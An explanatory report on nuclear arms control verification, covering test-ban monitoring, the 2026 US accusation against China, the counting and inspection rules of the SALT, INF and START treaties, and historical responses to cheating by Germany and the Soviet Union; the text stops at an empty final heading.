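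The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs its monitoring network. Seismometers detect underground tests, underwater microphones cover the oceans, and other sensors pick up very low-frequency sound waves in the air. A fourth set of stations collects radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. In February, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified, according to Floyd (2026), the organisation's executive secretary.

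The network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). This is about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's power and one three-hundredth of the 1974 cap. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It may detect much smaller explosions at former test sites, because analysts can compare new signals with records of old explosions there. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at the Livermore laboratory that this method could reveal explosions of a few tons.

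In the early 1990s many seismologists feared that mining would swamp the network with false alarms. Large countries together used about five million tonnes of chemical explosives a year, and a few hundred blasts exceeded 1,000 tonnes. If these had shaken the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test, stations would have recorded several suspicious events an hour. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than such calculations predicted. Mines usually fire many charges one after another, and typical mining and construction blasts produce signals roughly 30 to 100 times weaker than a well-buried single charge does.

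The CTBTO sends its data to governments, which decide for themselves whether a state has broken the ban. If the treaty were in force, a government could also request an on-site inspection, which would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because all 44 countries it lists must ratify it first, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. By September 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which adds that Moscow blames the United States for the delay.

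Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are definitely known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and North Korea's last test was in 2017. Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, notes that countries that have signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must still avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. A secret test by the United States, Russia or China would therefore violate a legal obligation, although nobody could demand an inspection.

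### What "zero yield" means

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Scientists in several countries check their weapons by compressing small amounts of plutonium with ordinary explosives. The chain reaction dies out on its own in a subcritical experiment but sustains itself and grows in a supercritical one, even if it releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) treats supercritical experiments as a violation of the ban.

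The negotiators used the same threshold. As Deep Cuts explains, they agreed that the treaty forbids any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, a rule known as the "zero-yield" standard. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), an advisory group of former officials and experts declared that all signatories share this standard. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) adds that the five oldest nuclear powers all understand the treaty this way.

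American compliance reports have been less clear. According to Arms Control Today, one said that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield and were inconsistent with the "U.S. 'zero-yield' standard". This could mean that Russia had secretly broken a limit it accepted, or that it defined the limit differently. The evidence was also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes a caveat in an earlier report that the United States did not know how many supercritical tests Russia had conducted, "if any". The United States had also said that Russia "probably" carried out weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018.

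Distant seismometers cannot settle a dispute over whether a very small experiment broke a test ban, because the nuclear part of the experiment may release less energy than the ordinary explosives around it. Someone would have to measure radiation at the site. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments in this way. Independent experts had recommended similar measures in 2005, and some governments had dismissed them as premature.

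Seismometers could measure explosions around the 150-kiloton cap, but governments argued about the exact size of each large test. Under a complete ban, any test that the network identifies is a breach whatever its size, but the smallest experiments leave no signal that a distant station could recognise.

### How much doubt a government will accept

Opponents of a complete ban have long warned that a state could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. The effect is real, but its usefulness to a cheat depends on many uncertain assumptions about the rock, the work of building a cavity and the other traces a test would leave. Daley summarises the work of Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification politics, who found that opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating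 as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the deception and the consequences if it failed.

Gallagher concludes that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification. Scientists can measure how small a test the monitoring network can detect and how often it raises a false alarm, but those measurements don't determine how much risk of undetected cheating a country should accept in exchange for a ban on everyone else's tests.

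Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, held the treaty to a very strict standard of verification a week before the US Senate rejected it. He argued that the ban is unverifiable because low-yield tests are so hard to detect, and that an elaborate monitoring network would make matters worse by falsely reassuring people, who would take a lack of evidence as proof that no test had happened. He cited reports that American intelligence could not decide whether Russia had tested a device on 8 September 1999. He added that Russia or China could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council.

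The veto is a serious weakness, and the network cannot detect explosions below a certain size. But Spring's conclusion assumes that a ban needs monitoring that catches almost every breach. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a much lower chance of detection can deter a state that would gain little by cheating. Liang reports a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that explosions below 100 tons would mainly help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs. Larger tests, up to 1 kiloton, could help a state improve its weapons. According to the study, a cheat would also struggle to predict how well a cavity would hide a test.

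The small gains from secret testing vary by country. The United States has the records of more than a thousand tests, while China is known to have conducted only 45. A few small secret tests could therefore teach Chinese designers more than American ones, which may be one reason US officials worry about such tests.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The future of the long pause in nuclear testing became less certain in the 2020s. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It said it was matching the position of the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and would not test unless the United States did. Russia remains a signatory, so the move was neither a breach of the treaty nor a withdrawal from it.

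On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion. In an interview a few days later, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, Trump said that Russia and China were testing and that the United States would test too.

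On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. He said China had also been preparing for tests of hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported that DiNanno also repeated an older charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests.

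China called the accusation completely groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also denies testing. DiNanno did mention Trump's announcement just before he accused China of testing, which suggests that he wanted to justify the announcement, but that motive doesn't show whether the accusation is true.

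The same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details, including a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then reported that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which the network can identify a test. The data could not show what had caused them and so did not support the American conclusion.

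A station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, also found a small signal from the region around Lop Nur, China's former test site. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is typical of explosions. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

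The American case depends heavily on decoupling. Using the 1980s formula with the constants for Semipalatinsk, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary buried explosion of about five tons. This is only a rough guide, because the formula comes from much larger tests at another site. If the event was a nuclear test of hundreds of tons, a cavity must have hidden nearly all of its signal. Nobody can infer the true yield from the seismic record without assuming how much the cavity muffled the explosion. The United States may have other intelligence about the event, but it has not published enough to settle the question.

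The Arms Control Association said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive nuclear test by September 2026, but believed that the White House was still exploring the option. On 30 September, American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of muffled nuclear tests. The US nuclear weapons agency repeated the accusation against China when it announced the experiment (NNSA, 2026).

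American and Chinese officials have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China raised the idea, according to CNN's sources. The informal talks covered test sites and laboratories, but Reuters could not confirm the story, as 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) notes. The CTBTO still trains for inspections, though it has no power to carry them out. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a field exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

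## Missile treaties, from satellite counting to on-site inspection

Satellites can count missile silos exactly, whereas distant seismometers could only estimate the power of a nuclear test. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles, in 1972, they limited things that their satellites could photograph, such as silos. Neither country let the other's inspectors near its missiles until 1988, and the United States and Russia did not agree to count the warheads that each missile actually carried until 2010.

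### Counting silos and submarines

Under the SALT I Interim Agreement, neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. A protocol allowed the United States up to 44 missile submarines with 710 launch tubes, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950. Satellites could easily detect both silos and submarines, because digging a silo takes months in the open and a submarine eventually has to leave its building hall. Missiles themselves could be hidden indoors, and the agreement did not limit how many a country made or stored.

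Even the promise not to hide launchers from satellites led to disputes. American crews put large shelters over Minuteman silos while refitting them, and the Soviet Union complained that it could not see the work. The United States made the shelters smaller in 1977.

The size of the missiles caused a more serious argument. The agreement forbade converting a silo for a light missile into one for a heavy missile, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. Washington announced its own definition, which Moscow did not accept. The Soviet Union then broke no agreed rule when it replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which could carry about three times the load.

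### More warheads on each missile

The agreement also left out warheads, which satellites could not count. By 1970 American engineers had developed a missile with a small steerable platform at its front end. The platform releases several warheads one after another, and each can hit a different target.

| Missile | Launchers at peak | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, United States | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
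| Poseidon, United States (on submarines) | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| SS-17, Soviet Union | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| SS-18, Soviet Union | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19, Soviet Union | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |

The American missiles in the table used 1,046 launchers but carried about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet missiles, which reached these numbers in the early 1980s, used 818 launchers and carried 5,840 warheads.

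This was circumvention, because each side multiplied the targets it could hit while keeping to a freeze meant to slow the competition. Neither side deceived the other, since the first Minuteman III missiles had entered service in 1970, two years before the signing, and the Soviet Union was open about wanting to catch up.

Each government had proposed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. The United States, which had already tested its own, offered to ban testing and deployment and asked for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which still needed to test, offered to ban production and deployment but not tests. Radars and listening posts could have monitored a test ban fairly well, but nobody could have monitored a production ban from outside the country.

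SALT II, signed in 1979, used those observable tests to limit multiple warheads indirectly. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. Each side could have up to 1,200 such launchers, including at most 820 for land-based intercontinental missiles, of which the Soviet Union had 818. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of intercontinental missile at the largest number already tested on that type.

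The rule could overstate a country's forces. At two sites in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like those for the SS-19, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. Each side also had to leave enough of its test signals uncoded for the other to check compliance. SALT II never took effect, but later treaties also assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile.

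### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three warheads, could reach all of western Europe, and travelled on a large truck. Satellites could photograph its bases but could not reliably count launchers that moved between garages and forests. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe.

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed their existing ones, neither would need to count the other's, because a single missile would prove a breach. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Crews burned, crushed, blew up or launched them. The treaty let them remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment first, so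 it did not require either side to destroy a warhead.

The negotiators gave each side several kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | What inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the declared numbers of missiles and launchers at each site | Summer of 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers | 1988 to 1991 |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site no longer held banned missiles | After each site closed |
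| Short-notice | Returned to current or former missile sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
| Continuous monitoring | Checked vehicles leaving one missile factory in each country | 1988 to 2001 |

American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, to monitor a Soviet missile factory. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. Inspectors measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold an SS-20, and could look inside eight missile canisters a year. To aid satellite monitoring, the Soviet Union also agreed to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and display the launchers within six hours of an American request, up to six times a year.

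These arrangements gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force undetected. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) likewise describe the usual aim of such treaties as detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

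Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. Its missile ban had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on satellites and other national technical means to check it.

### How two legal-looking tests could add up to a breach

The INF Treaty let a country fire a ship- or aircraft-launched missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land, provided that it used the launcher only for tests and that the launcher looked different from those for ground-launched missiles. This exception did not apply to missiles intended for use on land.

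According to the United States, Russia abused this exception to develop the 9M729, a cruise missile from the Novator design bureau. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said publicly in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. If both flights used the same missile, Russia had tested a mobile ground-launched missile capable of a forbidden range.

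Podvig and Woolf note that the United States agreed that Russia had never tested the 9M729 to a forbidden range from its mobile launcher. The U.S. accusation therefore depended on showing that the missile fired from that launcher was identical to one that had flown to a forbidden range from another launcher. Russia apparently maintained that they were different missiles.

Washington took years to make its suspicions public, and even longer to say what they were.

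| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Suspect flights begin, according to American officials quoted in the *New York Times* |
| End of 2011 | American officials see a compliance problem, according to the same report |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia, without naming the missile |
| November 2016 | The treaty's own commission meets on the matter for the first time |
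| Late 2017 | The United States names the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the two kinds of test |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

On these dates, the first private complaint came about five years after the first flights, and the public learned how the alleged breach worked about ten years after them. Early tests may not have looked suspicious, because a long flight from a fixed launcher was legal until something linked the missile to a mobile launcher. This may explain part of the delay before 2013, but it doesn't explain why the United States waited another four years to name the missile.

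Longer inspections might not have helped much. The permanent American team had been at Votkinsk, which assembled ballistic missiles, whereas Novator is in Yekaterinburg. Podvig and Woolf add that the negotiators designed the procedures to eliminate missiles that existed in the 1980s, not to measure new ones, and that the treaty defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely.

### Russia's answer and the public evidence

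Russia denied that it had ever tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a forbidden range, and complained that it had received no evidence. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés and journalists what it described as the missile's canister and launcher, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away, arguing that a display could not prove how far a missile flies. The canister's length limits the missile's size, but the missile's range also depends on its fuel, engine and warhead.

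Russia made charges of its own. It objected to American target missiles that flew to intermediate range in missile defence tests, and argued that armed drones were a kind of ground-launched cruise missile. Its most substantial complaint concerned the Mk 41 launcher, which American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had installed a land version in Romania for missile defence, and Russia said the Americans could convert it to hold Tomahawks.

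The United States rejected all these charges. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it launched a cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that the basic launcher could fire a cruise missile from the ground, which gave the Russian concern some technical basis, but it did not prove that the Romanian site had breached the treaty.

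By the end of 2018 the public knew the missile's name, its manufacturer and the alleged sequence of tests. The United States has never published the evidence that the missiles flown from the fixed and mobile launchers were the same. It shared that evidence with some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion. Podvig and Woolf think the evidence was by all indications convincing, but they criticise Washington for presenting its case piecemeal and for conducting much of the dispute outside the treaty's commission. Officials may have held back radar tracks or intercepted signals because publishing them might have shown Russia how the United States watched Russian test ranges.

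A breach is therefore probable, although outsiders still cannot check the decisive step. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, opposed the American withdrawal but likewise concluded in 2020 that Russia had probably violated the treaty and that the United States probably had not.

### START counts warheads by type

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, introduced on-site inspection for long-range missiles, which SALT had relied on satellites to monitor. It allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted by the treaty's own rules. As in SALT II, these rules assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Each SS-18 counted as ten, and inspectors could check that it carried no more. Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers fell by nearly half.

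A country could get around this system by adding warheads to an existing missile and declaring it a new type. START I therefore required a new type to differ substantially from existing ones. In the 2000s Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles and producing only the Topol-M, which carried one warhead. To maintain its warhead numbers, Russia put several on a Topol-M and in 2007 tested the result as a new missile, the RS-24.

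Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of additional warheads. The United States chose not to object. Because the two missiles were essentially identical, the parties agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher distinctively and attach a red box to the front of its canister. Inspectors could then tell the types apart, although the box was unrelated to the number of warheads inside.

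### New START counts the warheads on each missile

New START, which took effect in February 2011, stopped assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads, counting those actually on deployed missiles plus one for each bomber, however many weapons the bomber could carry. Each side could also have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile built for three warheads but carrying one now counted as one, so the other side needed a way to check how many it carried.

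The parties exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could check against the declared data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, and report its arrival, so that American satellites could follow it. A state would therefore have had to explain any missile with the wrong number or in the wrong place, and keep any secret missile away from every declared base.

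Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight of stored or converted weapons. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Before visiting a base for silo missiles, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors was coming. The team leader named the base only after landing, and within an hour the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers off it. When the inspectors reached the base, an officer told them which missiles were deployed there and how many warheads each one carried.

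The team chose a missile for inspection only after the host had declared a figure for every missile, so the host could not prepare the selected one or change its declaration. A crew then exposed the missile's front section to the inspectors.

The host could cover each warhead to hide its shape, as long as inspectors could still count the warheads. If the host said another object on the front section was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. They compared their count with the declared one and recorded the result in a report. This procedure eased the trade-off between transparency and security because it revealed the number of warheads without revealing their design.

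Inspecting one missile per visit could still expose cheating over several visits. Suppose a country with 500 missiles secretly added one warhead to every tenth missile. One random inspection would have a 10% chance of finding a false declaration, and ten would have a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The true chance would have been somewhat lower, since some inspections went to bomber bases. The country would have taken this risk for 50 extra warheads, about 3% of the limit.

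### From compliance to suspension

Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Russia, however, said it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted. In an annual report issued in 2020, the State Department found both sides in compliance but accused Russia of having violated the INF Treaty.

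Inspections probably contributed to this difference, since New START had them and the INF Treaty no longer did. But Russia also had more to lose by cheating on New START, which limited the American weapons that most threatened it. The Federation of American Scientists stressed this shared interest in arguing that a state that cheats on some agreements will not necessarily cheat on all. The two cases cannot show which factor mattered more.

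The parties paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to NTI, Russia refused American requests to restart them in 2022, and the United States found it noncompliant for refusing inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. The finding concerned procedures, not the number of Russian weapons.

President Putin announced the suspension in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would resume full participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped the inspections and data exchanges. In March a senior diplomat said it would also stop giving notice of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia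 soon clarified that it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that, the United States had to estimate the number without Russian declarations. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but could not determine whether it had complied throughout the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's judgement that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year.

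This finding is far from proof. A country with 1,549 warheads would exceed the limit if it returned one missile with several warheads to service before removing another. Before 2020, inspectors could have checked the declared figures, which satellites could not verify.

### What the two countries observe now

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit on American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons has replaced it. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally answered it, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

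Russia's foreign ministry said it assumed neither side was still bound by New START. Six days after the treaty expired, however, the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). The two governments reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement, but neither has confirmed an agreement. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of none, RFE/RL reported.

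The United States has promised no restraint of its own. DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the country had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use if the president ordered it. The United States and Russia both have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, and both can add warheads from storage without building new launchers. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads.

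In July, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of choosing an arms race after refusing to observe the limits voluntarily (Vedomosti, *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений*, 2026). Later that month, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that Washington had not spoken of directly increasing its warheads, but said it was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). Neither country now gives the other the data or access needed to count its deployed warheads.

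The ban on intermediate-range missiles has no successor either. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles in certain regions, but it abandoned that restraint in August 2025.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable for the dialogue (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, but it is unclear whether China has dropped that condition. On 5 December Lavrov said at a conference in Doha that reviving the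 earlier agreements with the United States would hardly be useful, Kommersant reported.

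## What happened after cheating was discovered

In 1936 British officials established that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was overweight, but Britain did not complain. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a state tempted to cheat fears its opponents' response rather than discovery itself, and that the opponents may prefer not to respond.

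American officials were then mainly debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought they were neglecting how to respond after detecting one. Even a government that expects its opponents to discover a breach may go ahead if it thinks it can talk them out of responding, or can get around or withstand their response.

### Why the injured state may hold back

Iklé had already examined the question in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation. He considered four possible consequences for a state caught cheating. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might respond politically, take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

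Fred Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) describes his other doubts about responses to cheating. Sanctions would worry a cautious government more than a reckless one. The injured country might also value its wider dealings with the cheat too much to risk them over a breach it could no longer prevent. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a cheat could exploit their weaknesses.

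Military measures raised a different problem, because merely resuming the banned activity might not deter cheating. Suppose two countries agree to stop nuclear tests, one tests in secret, and the other finds out and resumes its own tests. The cheat is then roughly where it would have been without the agreement, but it would have gained a lead if nobody had found out. Iklé summed up this reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter the cheat, the injured country would have to leave it worse off than before, for instance by starting a larger arms build-up. The injured country's own citizens would then have to pay for more weapons and live with a more dangerous rivalry.

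Coe and Vaynman are less pessimistic about simply ending the agreement. In their model, a state receives a reward for complying, which it loses if the agreement collapses. But this deters only a state that is better off with the agreement than without it. A defeated country that signed under threat of invasion may have no reward to lose.

In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), Koch, Scheber and Guthe ask the same twelve questions about four historical cases: German rearmament after the First World War, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea. The National Institute for Public Policy, which published the study, presents it as an answer to Iklé's question. The injured side got the breach reversed peacefully in only one of the four cases.

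### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Allied inspectors to go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. But the Allies asked Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate inspections, and the German army put it under a general who strongly opposed the treaty. His officers delayed visits, often citing safety, and sites almost always had warning of "surprise" inspections.

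The inspectors still got the German army to destroy nearly all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy artillery. They also found many breaches. In December 1924 they reported that Germany had re-created its banned general staff, was training volunteers outside the permitted army, held more equipment than allowed and had not finished converting its arms factories. It had also failed to reorganise its police, which the Allies feared could serve as a reserve army.

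Other work was harder to find. Starting in 1925, designers at the arms company Krupp, working under a false name, developed eight types of artillery and a family of tanks that they called light, medium and heavy "tractors". In the Soviet Union, the German army ran a tank school at Kazan as well as its air base at Lipetsk. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at Lipetsk, and every German aircraft manufacturer tested prototypes there.

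Some of the foreign work circumvented the treaty. German engineers designed submarines for Finland, Spain and Turkey, whose governments let German crews run the sea trials. The treaty did not explicitly forbid German-owned firms from producing arms abroad, as long as they did not ship them to Germany. By 1934, however, the German navy had smuggled the parts for twelve submarines into its base at Kiel.

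Britain and France could make Germany comply when they acted together. In 1920 they gave it more time to cut its army to 100,000 men but threatened to occupy more territory if it failed, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. The following year, another German government complied after they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

France and Britain were seldom united on enforcement. France wanted strict enforcement because it feared another invasion. Britain worried more about communism and French dominance of Europe, and many British officials considered the treaty too harsh. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany responded by refusing to admit French and Belgian inspectors, which stopped almost all inspections for most of the year, so the Allies lost much of their knowledge of what Germany was doing.

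In 1925 Germany offered its western neighbours a security treaty, which they signed at Locarno that October. The Allies withdrew from the northern Rhineland in January 1926, although most disarmament disputes were unresolved. That December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the secret rearmament to parliament, including the cooperation with the Soviet Union. Despite his speech, the inspectors left the next month. Responsibility for investigating breaches passed to the League of Nations, which never opened an investigation.

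The Allies behaved much as Iklé later predicted. They knew about many of the breaches, but most looked small, and good relations with Germany seemed more important than another confrontation. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the breaches of the 1920s had a dramatic military effect on its own. Together, though, they gave Hitler trained officers, tested designs and factories to build on.

In February 1935, Britain and France offered to replace the treaty's military clauses with equal limits. Hitler repudiated the clauses a month later. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised at Locarno to keep demilitarised. France was willing to act only with Britain, which referred the matter to the League. Koch and colleagues write that historians agree an Allied attack would have succeeded quickly because the German force was weak. But both governments greatly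 overestimated its strength, and they had not had inspectors in Germany for nine years.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union eventually admitted and reversed a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against missiles. A country could secretly manufacture interceptors and small radars, but a nationwide defence would also need very large radars to track incoming warheads. These took five to seven years each to build and could not be hidden from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, where they could warn of an attack but not track warheads over the interior.

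In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was eventually about 80 metres high. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the United States had missed the site for a year or more, perhaps because it had no reason to search the region closely.

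Former Soviet officials say that planners first chose a legal site at Norilsk, in the Arctic. Building on frozen ground there would have been difficult and expensive, so the leadership moved the project to Krasnoyarsk. It expected the United States to notice the breach but treat it as a technicality. If this account is right, the Soviet Union was relying on a weak American response rather than on secrecy.

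Soviet diplomats said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But it faced the horizon, while a radar built to track objects in space would have pointed upwards. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet representatives had to concede in the treaty's commission that the radar was poorly suited to the task.

In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on new radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow also considered illegal. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in that complaint. Mikhail Gorbachev later offered to remove the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if the United States promised not to leave the treaty. He then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington rejected each offer and insisted that only the foundations of the two main buildings could remain.

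In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament the radar was a clear violation. He claimed the leadership had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because he had signed a memorandum on the Soviet negotiating position in 1987. By February 1993 workers had reduced the larger building from 19 storeys to five.

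### What persuaded Gorbachev

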